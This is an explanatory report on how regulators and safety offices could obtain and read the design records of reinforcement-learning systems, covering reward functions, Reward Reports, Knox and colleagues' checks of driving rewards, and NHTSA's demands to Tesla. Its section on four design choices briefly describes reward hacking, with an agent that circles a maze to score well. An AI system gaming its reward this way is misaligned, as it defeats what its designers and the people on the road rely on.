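# Giving public safety authorities access to the design records of reinforcement-learning systems

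## Reinforcement learning, its design records and the offices that might read them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The software takes an action, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that lead to a high total score. Its designers write the rule that gives the score, called the reward function, instead of specifying the right behaviour. Companies and road agencies now use RL in driverless taxis, video feeds, motorway speed signs and data-centre cooling.

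Design records are the documents in which developers state or explain the choices behind a reinforcement-learning (RL) system: the reward function, a description of the simulator, a test report, a log of changes. They matter for public safety because a system's score measures only what the designers thought to put in it, so a system can score very well and still do harm. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) traces the main risks of ordinary machine learning to a model's outputs, and those of RL to the specification. The specification is the designers' full statement of the task: what the system observes, what it may do, what earns reward and how far ahead it plans. The white paper proposes that developers record these choices in a standard document, the Reward Report, and keep it up to date.

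### One junction

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained a controller for the lights at a single four-way junction. Its observations are the number of vehicles in each lane and the time each current green has lasted. Its actions are eight pairs of movements that can have a green together, and at each decision point it selects one pair. The reward is

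r = −Σ dᵥ / 300

where dᵥ is the delay of vehicle v in seconds, the sum runs over every vehicle on the approaches, and 300 seconds is the longest delay the researchers expected. Ten cars held for 30 seconds cost one point, and so does a single car held for five minutes. An ambulance counts as one vehicle. A pedestrian does not count at all.

The planning horizon is how far into the future an action's consequences count in training. Kwesiga and colleagues set it with a discount rate of 0.99, which means a reward loses one per cent of its weight with each further decision, so a delay 69 decisions away counts about half as much as a delay now. Gilbert and colleagues use a self-driving car to show why the choice can matter a good deal. The car may learn to slam on the brakes just before each stop sign if the horizon is too short. If it is too long, the car may crawl along well below the speed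 limit to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles ahead.

The researchers trained the controller in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, for 5,000 simulated hours. The junction was imaginary and had no right turns, and the simulated drivers followed the program's default behavior. The researchers fixed the minimum green times and the pauses between conflicting greens rather than leaving them to be learned, and the software blocks any action that would break those rules before the controller can select it.

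On the traffic it had trained on, the controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement, compared with well-tuned conventional lights that respond to detected cars. A version trained on one pattern of trips did worse than the conventional lights on the eastbound movements when the researchers tested it on a very different pattern. A version trained on three patterns held up much better, but drivers in two quiet left turns, with 60 vehicles an hour each, waited slightly longer than under the conventional lights. Anyone who had read the reward formula could have guessed this before the first test. Kwesiga and colleagues attribute the longer waits to the formula's goal of the lowest total delay, which may give less priority to a movement with little traffic.

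A city that installed a reinforcement-learning controller for its traffic lights would probably have to retrain it when a school opened or a bridge closed. Each retraining can change how the lights behave without changing how the roadside equipment looks. The lights would also change the traffic, because drivers move to roads they find faster. Gilbert and colleagues call this exo-feedback, in which the surroundings change in response to the system and gradually stop matching the conditions it was trained on.

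### The records a project leaves

A project of this kind produces at least seven sorts of record.

| Record | What a reader can find in it |
|---|---|
| Reward function and its revisions | What the system pursues, what the designers left out, what they re-weighted after trouble |
| Simulator assumptions | Conditions the system has never met, such as snow or a dead sensor |
| Hard limits on actions | Dangers the designers did not trust training to prevent |
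| Training data | Places, hours and road users that are missing |
| Test results | Where performance fell, including tests the developer did not publish |
| Rejected alternatives | Risks the designers knew about, and what a safer option would have cost |
| Change log | Which version was running on a given day, and how it differed from the one before |

Simulator assumptions may be the most useful item in the design records. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained traffic-signal controllers in one simulator and ran them in a second, altered one that stood in for the real street. They broke one assumption at a time: the sensors, the timing of the controller's actions, the behaviour of traffic, and the objective. Performance fell in all four cases, and it fell most when the lights took 20 to 60 seconds to carry out a change the controller had requested. A line in a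 simulator description stating that signals change at once can therefore be what an inspector most needs to see. The team also tested 18 remedies, and in some settings the controller performed worse with any of them than with none.

Al Rafi and colleagues also tried objectives that the training simulator could not measure, including near-collisions and carbon dioxide. They left pedestrians for later work, and Kwesiga and colleagues had left them out of the reward. That omission is a choice, since *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) included both groups in the task and reports waits up to 67 per cent shorter for pedestrians and up to 39 per cent shorter for vehicles.

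Reinforcement learning has controlled the posted speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, since March 8, 2024. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which uses 67 sets of overhead signs on a road that carries some 160,000 vehicles a day. The reward has three weighted terms, which penalise a high limit in congested traffic, favour a smooth step-down ahead of a queue, and favour high limits when the road is clear. In the training simulator, 5 per cent of drivers obeyed the signs. The system is also subject to hard constraints. For instance, the posted limit may not fall by more than 10 mph from one sign to the next, and it must stay close to the actual speed of traffic.

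The headline figure is that the learned policy runs the signs "up to 98% of the time", with those limits overriding it for the rest. Across all westbound signs over six months, however, the share was 81 per cent, and in the westbound peak hour it was 78 per cent. Most of the difference is benign, because training assumed that every sign could show 70 mph, and six in each direction are not allowed to. But even without those signs, the eastbound share in the peak hour was only 86.5 per cent. An official who had seen only the headline figure would think that the fixed rules hardly ever overrode the policy, when at rush hour they did so quite often.

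Zhang and colleagues also report a 26 per cent fall in the crash rate. They call the data preliminary, and they compare the road with how it was before it had variable limits, so the effect of the learned policy cannot be separated from that of the signs themselves. As for the change log, the project had been through 16 software releases by December 2024. Each went through about a month of testing on live data and then a checklist of required responses before it controlled traffic.

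### Systems already in service

The best-known case is driving. The driverless-taxi company Waymo uses RL to train its driving software in a simulator, with rewards and penalties for the software's actions, according to its December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. In a slower loop, a program called the Critic flags poor driving by the real fleet, and Waymo turns those events into new training data and releases the retrained software once it has cleared the company's safety process. RL is only part of the training. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an independent account from Understanding AI, describes a network that also learns by predicting the actions in recorded driving.

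The fleet has since passed 200 million miles without a driver. Waymo's later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This checker is itself an AI system and uses techniques such as RL. The hard limits on the Nashville signs are a few lines of arithmetic that an outsider could verify in an afternoon, but a reviewer of Waymo's learned checker would also need the checker's own design records. Neither post gives the rewards and penalties or their weights.

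Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, are a second field that uses RL. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) describes how YouTube uses a large model to predict how a user will respond to an item, and a policy derived from RL to select an action based on those predictions, such as whether to send a notification. RL's role in a recommender can be small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the learned policy in YouTube's 2019 recommender affected only which videos entered the ranking process, and that the company judged it on the time users spent watching. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has expanded its use of RL. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) covers a recommender, tuned to user preferences with RL, that the company tried on 5 per cent of traffic in feeds with 400 million daily users. It now handles all the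 traffic in one line of the business.

The third field is cooling. RL has set the airflow at one of Meta's data-centre regions since 2021. Meta reports in *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) that this cut the energy used by supply fans by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent. The company trained the system in a simulator because learning on live equipment risked overheating, and it has begun to extend the method to its other sites. However, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) found that most data centres still use conventional controllers that staff tune by hand, and the Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable between sites.

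RL for traffic lights is mostly still at the research stage, and Kwesiga and colleagues list several obstacles to its use in the field. Some cities do control their lights with some form of AI. In August 2026 Beijing Daily reported, under a headline about an "AI traffic officer", that software agents were controlling the lights at 62 junctions in the city's Chaoyang district. The article does not mention RL. An authority investigating such a system would have to find out whether and how it learned before it knew which records to look for.

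### The offices and their questions

Gilbert and colleagues had three audiences in mind for design records: trade and commerce regulators, standards agencies, and civil-society groups that study the unforeseen effects of AI. Other public offices also have a stake in these records, and not all offices want the same documents.

A product-safety regulator asks whether the design is safe enough in every unit on the market and whether it stays safe after retraining. It would begin with the reward function, the hard limits and the test results. An accident investigator works backwards from one event to find out which version was running at the time, what had changed since the previous version, and whether the designers had considered and rejected something that would have prevented the crash. The important records for the investigator are the change log and the rejected alternatives.

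Police and fire crews want to know what a self-driving vehicle will do when an officer waves it through a red light or a hose lies across the lane, and how to stop it. They could learn this from the records of its hard limits and its tests at emergency scenes, but the weights in its reward function would be of little help. Someone would need to put the answers in a form crews can use at the roadside at night.

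A city transport department, which may itself be the buyer, asks whether the system saves time for drivers or pedestrians, and for the main road or the side streets. An emergency-management office has to consider days when conditions are very different from the training data. An evacuation sends most of a city's traffic in one direction, and the junction controller trained on a single traffic pattern failed when the direction of traffic changed sharply. The same office might ask a video company how a flood warning would rank in a feed that rewards watch time.

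A consumer or competition authority asks whom the reward serves. In 2024 Kuaishou ran an RL recommender on its live-streaming feed for over 20 million users, and *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) states that the aim is platform revenue. A consumer or competition authority is not strictly a public safety authority, meaning a public body with a duty to protect people from physical harm, but it may have a stronger claim than a public safety authority to see a recommender's reward function.

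### Routes of access, and secrets

No law deals specifically with RL records. An authority that wants them has to rely on powers that legislators wrote for other subjects, such as vehicles, aircraft, medical devices or financial markets. Those powers give access in three ways.

- Routine filing: the developer must hand over a record as a matter of course, for example to get approval. The authority need not suspect anything first, but it receives only what the form lists, and an old form may have no line for a reward function.
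- Demand power: the authority must ask for a record, and the developer must then supply it. This can reach much further into the files, as long as the officials know what to ask for.
- Inspection in place: officials read a record that stays in the developer's hands. Fewer copies exist to leak. On the other hand, officials who come back a year later to compare versions may have only their notes.

Developers' main objection to all three is commercial secrecy. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. The weights in a driving company's reward function could well qualify, but the Nashville control code could not, because Zhang and colleagues have published it. Confidential business information (CBI) is a wider category in US practice, covering commercial information that an agency may hold but not publish. It can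 include information that would not normally be called a trade secret, such as a supplier's prices or a planned launch date. A CBI label restricts publication but does not stop the agency from reading the record. Whether the agency may then pass the record to a fire department depends on the law under which the record was filed.

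## Reward Reports and what a reader can learn from a reward function

An authority with the power to demand records still has to name the ones it wants. The Reward Report would give it a single document to ask for. Gilbert and colleagues proposed it in February 2022 specifically for RL systems. It is only a proposal, and a developer who writes a Reward Report does so voluntarily.

### Four design choices and their risks

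The proposal rests on four choices that designers make when they specify a system. Gilbert and colleagues pair each choice with a risk.

The further ahead a system plans, the more of the world it can learn to influence. A video recommender with a long planning horizon, for instance, can learn what keeps both creators and viewers on the platform. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues call this risk "inappropriate flow", meaning that information starts to move between groups in ways that no law or custom anticipated. They conclude that outside regulators would need to see the set-ups the designers considered and rejected, as well as the one they chose.

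A badly chosen reward can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way nobody wanted. The white paper gives the example of an agent that scores better the closer it gets to its goal and learns to go around a maze instead of through it. Designers can look for such problems with an ablation study, in which they remove one part of the reward at a time and watch how the system's behaviour changes.

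Designers also prune information, leaving out observations to reduce the computing that training requires. A car can learn to keep a standard distance from everyone far more easily than it can learn to tell from a pedestrian's eyes that she is about to cross. Gilbert and colleagues use "regulatory capture" in an unusual sense, for the risk that once such cars dominate the roads, other people will have to behave in ways the sensors can register, and public agencies may redesign streets to suit. Their example is Tesla's switch to cameras alone for its Autopilot software, a case of ordinary machine learning. They complain that Tesla did not document how the switch affected, for example, the distance its cars keep from the vehicle in front.

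The last choice is to train several agents together. The risk is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once somebody aims at it. The white paper cites the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly produced a trillion-dollar loss. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to show that losses cannot spread beyond a set limit, and to list the simulated environments they used so that regulators can check the agents' behaviour themselves.

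### What goes into a Reward Report

A Reward Report has six parts:

- System details: who runs the system, the dates between which this reward function is in force, and whom to contact.
- Optimisation intent: the goal in words, the planning horizon, the reason for using learning at all, and known failures of similar systems. It also lists oversight metrics, which the designers monitor but leave out of the reward.
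- Institutional interface: whose job the system takes over, who else has an interest in it, and how people can contest what it does.
- Implementation: how the designers built and scaled the reward, what the system observes, how often they retrain it, and which other algorithms they tried.
- Evaluation: the simulator or data used for testing, the results, and the safety standards the system has to meet.
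- System maintenance: how often the developer will revisit the report, which events will force an early update, and a change log.

The update triggers matter most to an outside office. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper that turns the outline into a template, gives two examples. One is a safety measure crossing a set threshold, and the other is an audit demand from a group the report named in advance. A fire department could be such a group, although the paper does not suggest this.

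A model card sets out what a trained model is for and how well it performs, and a datasheet describes how a data set was made and what it contains. Developers write both of these older kinds of document once the model or data set exists. A Reward Report describes the problem the system is meant to solve, and developers would start it before deployment and keep revising it while the system is in service. The companion paper argues that issuing a new model card with every release would not be enough, because a model card leaves out why the designers chose a particular learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would change their minds. A model card also suits a component that engineers can reuse in many products, such as a face detector, whereas a Reward Report covers one system in one place.

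Gilbert and colleagues filled in the template for four systems. The traffic-control example is Project Flow, a framework for training controllers on roads where automated and human-driven cars mix. The others are a chatbot, a game-playing program and MovieLens, a film-recommendation site that a research group at the University of Minnesota has run since 1997. MovieLens is the mildest of the four, but its report has the longest change log. The site orders films by

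0.9 × (rank by predicted rating) + 0.1 × (rank by recent popularity)

where each rank runs from 0 to 1 and popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days. Strictly, this is not RL. The site plans one step ahead and retrains an ordinary predictive model.

The log runs from August 1997 to March 2015. The entry for February 2003 records a new recommendation method, half-star ratings, and a rule that new users must rate 15 films before they get recommendations. According to another part of the report, the site later dropped the rule because rating the films took people nearly seven minutes on average, and about one in eight gave up.

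The change log also omits the only change to the reward that the report mentions, the addition of popularity to the formula in version 4.0, in November 2014. The log entry for that version lists a new star graphic and a deleted legend, but the change to the formula appears only under performance metrics. With a similar omission in the report on a more dangerous system, an accident investigator who went straight to the change log could miss the change that mattered, even though the developer had disclosed it.

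Outsiders can complete the Reward Report template only with information the developer makes available. Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 from published material and with help from its designers, but they could not state how often Meta would retrain the chatbot, and they found no direct way for users to contest an answer beyond voting it down. In the report on DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the entry for implementation tricks that strongly affect performance is "Not documented."

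### The intended readers, and the uptake so far

The white paper names organizations under each of its three audiences, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Food and Drug Administration, and civil-society groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute. It does not list police, fire crews, emergency managers or accident investigators.

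The omission probably follows from the legal argument, since Gilbert and colleagues derive their audiences from competition law, liability law and the law governing public agencies. But it is odd given their own examples. One is the 2016 blackout in South Australia, which did not involve RL. Extreme weather and low output from wind farms cut the supply, the grid automatically drew more power from neighbouring Victoria, the link between the two states overloaded, and South Australia's system failed completely. Emergency services have to deal with the results of such an event, so they would have good reason to ask beforehand what assumptions about storms were built into the control system.

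Another example is a fleet of self-driving cars that learns to game the traffic signals in a residential neighbourhood. Gilbert and colleagues ask, much as an accident investigator would, whether the fault would lie with designers who failed to record the behaviour, city planners who allowed the fleet in despite a warning, or managers who hid the report.

The liability argument may also discourage developers from writing candid reports, because their lawyers will probably notice that a written record of a risk shows the designers foresaw it. The white paper accepts that greater transparency could shift the burden of liability onto the producer.

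Developers do not seem to have taken up the template. Its inventors opened a public repository for reports and suggested that the US standards institute NIST refer to Reward Reports in its AI risk framework. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a text on the training method behind many chatbots, cites the white paper, but a citation does not show that developers use the template. European Union law requires documentation for high-risk AI to state what the system is designed to optimise for, which is only one item in a Reward Report.

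Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, proposes a similar record for healthcare, with model cards as a precedent. This "evidence card" would list every component of the reward, every constraint, the people who chose them and the policies that developers rejected. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a research system for AI agents that use software tools. The system stores each version of a reward, the version it came from and the criteria that changed. If developers used a similar system for cars, they would not have to remember to write log entries like the one MovieLens lacks.

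### Checking published reward functions

A Reward Report is worth demanding only if a reader can find dangers in a reward function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) give good evidence that this is possible in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected 19 papers on RL for self-driving cars, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined 10 of them in depth. They applied eight checks, most of which need little more than arithmetic. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning sign.

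| Check | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers paid for style; of the 8 examined in depth, none discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | A plainly worse trip scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores better than staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
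| Loopholes | The trained system exploits a gap in the reward | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Missing factors | The reward ignores something people care about, such as comfort | No count |
| Redundant factors | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the trained system looks right | All 8 teams that described their process |
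| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the length of a time step | 9 of 10 |

Shaping means adding points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, so that the system learns faster. The reward functions in the papers gave cars points for overtaking, staying in the middle of the lane and not changing lanes. Each is sensible most of the time, but rewarding a car for not changing lanes also discourages it from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

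The last row of the table matters for access because only one of the ten papers fully described the problem the system was trained on. Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the researchers, who were academics with good reason to be open. An authority that relied on what a company chose to publish would presumably learn less, and it could not count on the company to supply the rest when asked.

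For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could apply this check to nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash more points. One of the seven was for a racing video game, which they say should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

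A reader can tell from the reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, that its collision penalty has almost no effect, without running the simulator. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the car earns one point for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points if a collision wrecks it completely. A car that is wrecked halfway through a one-kilometre trip therefore scores about 500, while a car that stays parked scores 0.

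None of the nine reward functions scores a crash above a safe arrival, which limits what this result shows. A crash ends the trip, so the car loses the reward it would have received for the rest of the way. A system trained on the CARLA reward therefore still has an incentive to avoid crashing, but it has no incentive to stay at home when the risk is high, which is the subject of the third check.

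### How much risk a reward function accepts

Suppose that a completed trip scores S, staying parked scores I and a crash scores C, with S the highest and C the lowest. If a fraction q of trips ends in a crash, driving earns (1 − q)S + qC on average. That is more than I as long as

q < (S − I) / (S − C)

With S = 100, I = 0 and C = −900, the limit is 100/1,000, or one crash in ten trips. A car that crashed on one trip in eleven would still score higher by driving than by staying parked. When a crash scores higher than staying parked, as in the seven cases above, the fraction is greater than one, so driving scores higher even if a crash is certain.

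One of the two reward functions that passed the second check came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing junctions. Their controller gained 1 point for getting across, lost 10 for a collision, and lost 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds, which gives S = 0.8. A crash halfway through gives C = −10.1. A car that never moves loses points until the simulation stops after 20 seconds, so I = −1. The limit is then 1.8/10.9, or roughly one crossing in six.

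To bring that down to one crossing in a million, the designers would have had to set the collision penalty at about 1.8 million points instead of 10. The tolerated crash rate also depends on the simulation's time limit, which doesn't appear in the reward formula. Isele and colleagues let the simulation run for 60 seconds when the view was blocked. With the other assumptions unchanged, a parked car would then score −3, and the tolerated crash rate would rise to about one crossing in three. The reward function therefore allows twice as many crashes at the junctions where the driver can see least.

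Knox and colleagues converted the limits into kilometres per collision and compared them with crash rates for American drivers. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest would favour driving at 2,000 times that teenager's crash rate. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, which makes people look somewhat safer than they are, but unreported minor collisions could hardly explain such a large gap.

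Designers have a reason for keeping collision penalties low. A system that is still learning crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is very large, the system may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a system that already drives passably, or raise the penalty in stages until it reaches its proper value. A low penalty in an early version may therefore be harmless, so an authority has to find out which version of the reward the finished system was trained on.

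### What the formula leaves out

All of these reward functions came from research papers published between 2017 and 2020. The study shows that a careful reader can find serious faults in a reward function by reading it. It does not show that the cars now on the road have such faults, and outsiders cannot check because Waymo does not publish its rewards and penalties.

A company may also have no formula to hand over, because its developers may have trained the reward function on examples of good driving or on people's choices between pairs of trips. The older methods learn only the weights on a list of factors that the designers drew up, so a reader can at least see the list, but a neural network may not have one. Knox and colleagues see no way to evaluate a learned reward fully without already knowing what the right reward would be, and they consider blind trust in a learned reward unacceptable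 where safety is at stake. Even a neural network gives each trip a score, though, so their checks still work in part, and an official who cannot read the reward function can still ask for S, I and C.

Hand-written rewards that combine many terms are also difficult to interpret because the terms come in different units. Comfort, fuel, delay and injury are all converted to points, usually with weights that the designers found by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. An official could then compare the penalty for a fatal crash with the value that the US Department of Transportation puts on preventing a death, which was $11.6 million in 2020.

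The most serious objection is that a trained system may not behave as its reward function would lead a reader to expect. Training can stop short of the best possible score, or reach it in a way nobody predicted. In most of the eight papers with shaped rewards, the researchers judged their systems by some measure other than the reward, so a reader cannot tell whether frequent collisions came from a poor reward or from poor learning. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of RL for programming tools, recommends checking directly that a stand-in measure tracks real success. For a car, that means testing how it behaves on the road, whatever its reward function.

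An official who read only the reward function could condemn a safe system, or approve one whose hard limits did not work, because those limits can be enforced outside the reward. A system whose reward function has no collision term might still be safe if separate software blocks every dangerous action. On Interstate 24, such limits overrode the learned policy quite often at rush hour. Google's RL system for cooling data centres also depended on two layers of checks against limits that its operators had set. Zhao argues that in medicine the absolute prohibitions belong outside the reward, because a system can accept even a very large penalty if it gains enough elsewhere.

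So a reader needs much more than the formula. The time step, discount rate, time limit and the events that end a trip all affect the score, as the junction example shows. The reader also needs the hard limits with a count of how often they intervened, the results of behavioural tests, and the change log that ties each of these to a version. Zhao would add the conditions under which the chosen policy stops being acceptable, and the page listing them could be the most useful one in the file for an emergency-management office.

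An authority could learn some of this without seeing any secrets. It could choose a set of standard trips, such as a clear road, a blocked junction and a street with a fire hose across it, and require the developer to report S, I and C for each one. The developer would not have to disclose the weights. It could even multiply all its scores by a secret positive number and add a second secret number to each, since neither step changes (S − I)/(S − C). The authority would have to pick the trips itself, and it would need a way to confirm that the scores came from the reward function used in training.

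## The US road-safety agency's demands for Tesla's design records, 2025 to 2026

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, could demand such scores from a carmaker. NHTSA sets performance standards for vehicles but, unlike authorities in Europe, does not approve designs before sale. Each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to meet them.

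So NHTSA does not routinely receive design files. It sees design records mainly by demanding them under section 30166 of title 49 of the US Code. Three of its demands to Tesla, from December 2025, July 2026 and September 2026, show how much of a company's internal records it can demand. They are analogous to demands for the design records of RL systems, but not a clear example of them. The first two concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives while a human supervises. Parts of FSD clearly learn from data, but NHTSA's letters do not establish whether Tesla trained any of it with RL.

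The first two demands were information requests, which are letters from NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a company that fails to answer fully and on time risks a fine of as much as $27,874 a day for each violation. For a series of connected violations, the maximum is $139,356,994. A single violation would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum. The third demand was a special order, which a company must answer under oath. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the same fines and adds a warning of up to 15 years in prison for falsifying or withholding information.

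NHTSA also requires companies to routinely report crashes that involve driver-assistance or self-driving software, under its Standing General Order of 2021. NHTSA (2025) found that Tesla submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes, although most of these were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the delays. The crash reports do not describe designs, but they help start the investigations in which NHTSA asks for design records, so a late report can also delay that request.

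### December 2025: red lights and wrong lanes

On December 3, 2025, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about FSD cars that had apparently broken traffic laws. The agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports of cars running red lights, entering oncoming lanes or going straight from a lane marked for turning.

Much of the letter concerns the incidents themselves. For each alleged crash, NHTSA wanted a timeline that began 30 seconds before the first violation and showed what the software had perceived, what it planned to do and what it told the driver. Three of the 11 requests go deeper into the design:

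- Request 8 covers every test, simulation and study that might relate to the violations, with the metrics Tesla used and the values it judged them against.
- Request 9 covers every change to the hardware or software that might relate to them. Tesla had to give the date, the reason, its view of the effect on safety, and the version numbers before and after.
- Request 10 covers the system's "theory of operation". Tesla had to explain how FSD recognises signals and signs, what it does when the map and the cameras disagree, how consistently it obeys traffic law, and how the company decides that a feature no longer needs the label "beta".

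The answer to Request 9 would look much like the change log of a Reward Report, except that Tesla would compile it afterwards and for a regulator. A log that engineers keep as they work is harder to tidy up. That is partly why it matters that NHTSA asked for drafts as well as final documents. Rejected alternatives are also more likely to remain in drafts than in a finished report. NHTSA defines documents to include emails, working notes and program libraries, and it counts a copy with one extra comment as a separate document.

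Tesla could withhold material on grounds of legal privilege, such as advice from its lawyers. It then had to give NHTSA a list of the withheld items, with the date, subject or title, sender and all recipients of each.

### July 2026: fog, glare and "Radar Saves Us"

The second letter, which sent Tesla 24 further requests on July 2, 2026, came out of an investigation that NHTSA had opened in 2024 and had since upgraded to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines the alleged defect narrowly: FSD may not detect that glare, fog or airborne dust has degraded the cameras' view, and may not warn the driver. NHTSA was examining nine crashes.

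This letter is far more technical than the one from December, probably because officials had already read a batch of Tesla's files. Tesla's earlier answer had included an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". In Request 4, NHTSA asked for all the emails, meeting notes, project-tracking tickets and test records behind it, and for an explanation of how it related to later design changes. Tesla had switched to cameras alone in 2021, and Gilbert and colleagues complained that the company had not documented the change. The document's title suggests that someone at Tesla had written about what radar could do, but it does not show whether Tesla's engineers thought the switch was a mistake.

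In Request 5, NHTSA asked Tesla to define "regressions", a measure of performance that often appeared in the company's internal papers. It also asked for any earlier definitions and whether the formula had changed. In software, a regression is usually something that a new version does worse than the old one. A count of regressions can fall because the software has improved or because somebody has narrowed the definition.

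An official who had never seen Tesla's files could not have written either request. This is a weakness of the power to demand records, because the first letter in any investigation has to be vague, and the precise questions come only in the second or third. In this case they came about two years after the investigation began.

#### Training data and thresholds

Request 15 comes closest to asking about the internals of a learning system. For two pieces of software, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker, NHTSA asked for the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples that showed fog, glare or dust, and the dates on which Tesla had changed the data. A training set with millions of examples from clear days and a few dozen from foggy ones would help explain a crash in fog.

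NHTSA also asked Tesla to provide ten randomly selected training examples for each condition that triggers the failsafe, with Tesla making the selection. A company that chose its own examples would be tempted to send ones without problems.

The same request covers the classification threshold and the counts of correct detections, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. A classifier of this kind typically gives each scene a score, such as the probability p that the cameras cannot see properly, and acts when the score passes a threshold t. Suppose a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. Acting is then better on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, so the best threshold is

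t = F / (F + M)

A threshold of 0.8 implies that F is four times M, so designers who chose it would be treating a needless alarm as four times as bad as a missed bank of fog. With a threshold of 0.1, a miss would count nine times as much as a false alarm. Both thresholds are invented examples, and the formula assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. A team may well have found its threshold by trial and error, without writing down F or M, but a reader can still calculate the implied ratio.

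In Request 16, NHTSA asked Tesla which updates since April 2023 had reduced false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates had changed the number of misses. Even without a reward function, officials could learn a good deal from the answers about how Tesla had chosen to weigh false alarms against misses, but only for the detection of poor visibility.

#### Warnings, limits and advertising

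Some of NHTSA's other requests would interest an emergency-management office more than the thresholds would. NHTSA asked from what distance FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise. Anyone planning a wildfire evacuation would want the figures for smoke, although NHTSA requested them for a defect investigation.

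In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In Request 14, NHTSA asked why, and what studies Tesla had done on how the change affected safety. The agency also listed 15 public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each matched the system's intended and demonstrated capabilities. Comparing these statements with the internal list of conditions that the system cannot recognise would be useful.

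NHTSA required metadata with every document, including its authors, creation date and modification history. This metadata could reveal a change that was missing from a log, as the new ranking formula was missing from the MovieLens log.

### September 2026: the Cybercab's certificate

The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built driverless taxi, has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the population at 1,000 vehicles.

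The special order, signed by the agency's chief counsel, followed a week later with 21 requests. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, calls it an escalation from a request to a legal demand. That somewhat overstates the difference, because an ordinary information request carries the same fines. The main addition was that a responsible Tesla officer had to swear under oath that the company had searched its files diligently and that the answers were complete and correct.

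The dispute is about standards that assume a human driver. One requires a foot control for the service brakes, and Tesla had to explain how the Cybercab, which has no brake pedal, complies, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had relied on temporary controls to certify the car. If so, Tesla would need to explain how it could remove them without breaking the law against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla could have applied for an exemption, but that would limit production, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports, and Tesla argues that the car already complies.

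Request 9 of the order is worth copying. In it, NHTSA demanded any information indicating that the car does not comply, including tests that Tesla had considered invalid. An authority could likewise ask the developer of an RL system for every failed test run, including those the team discarded because of a supposed simulator fault, since a request for "test results" might produce only the runs the team considered valid.

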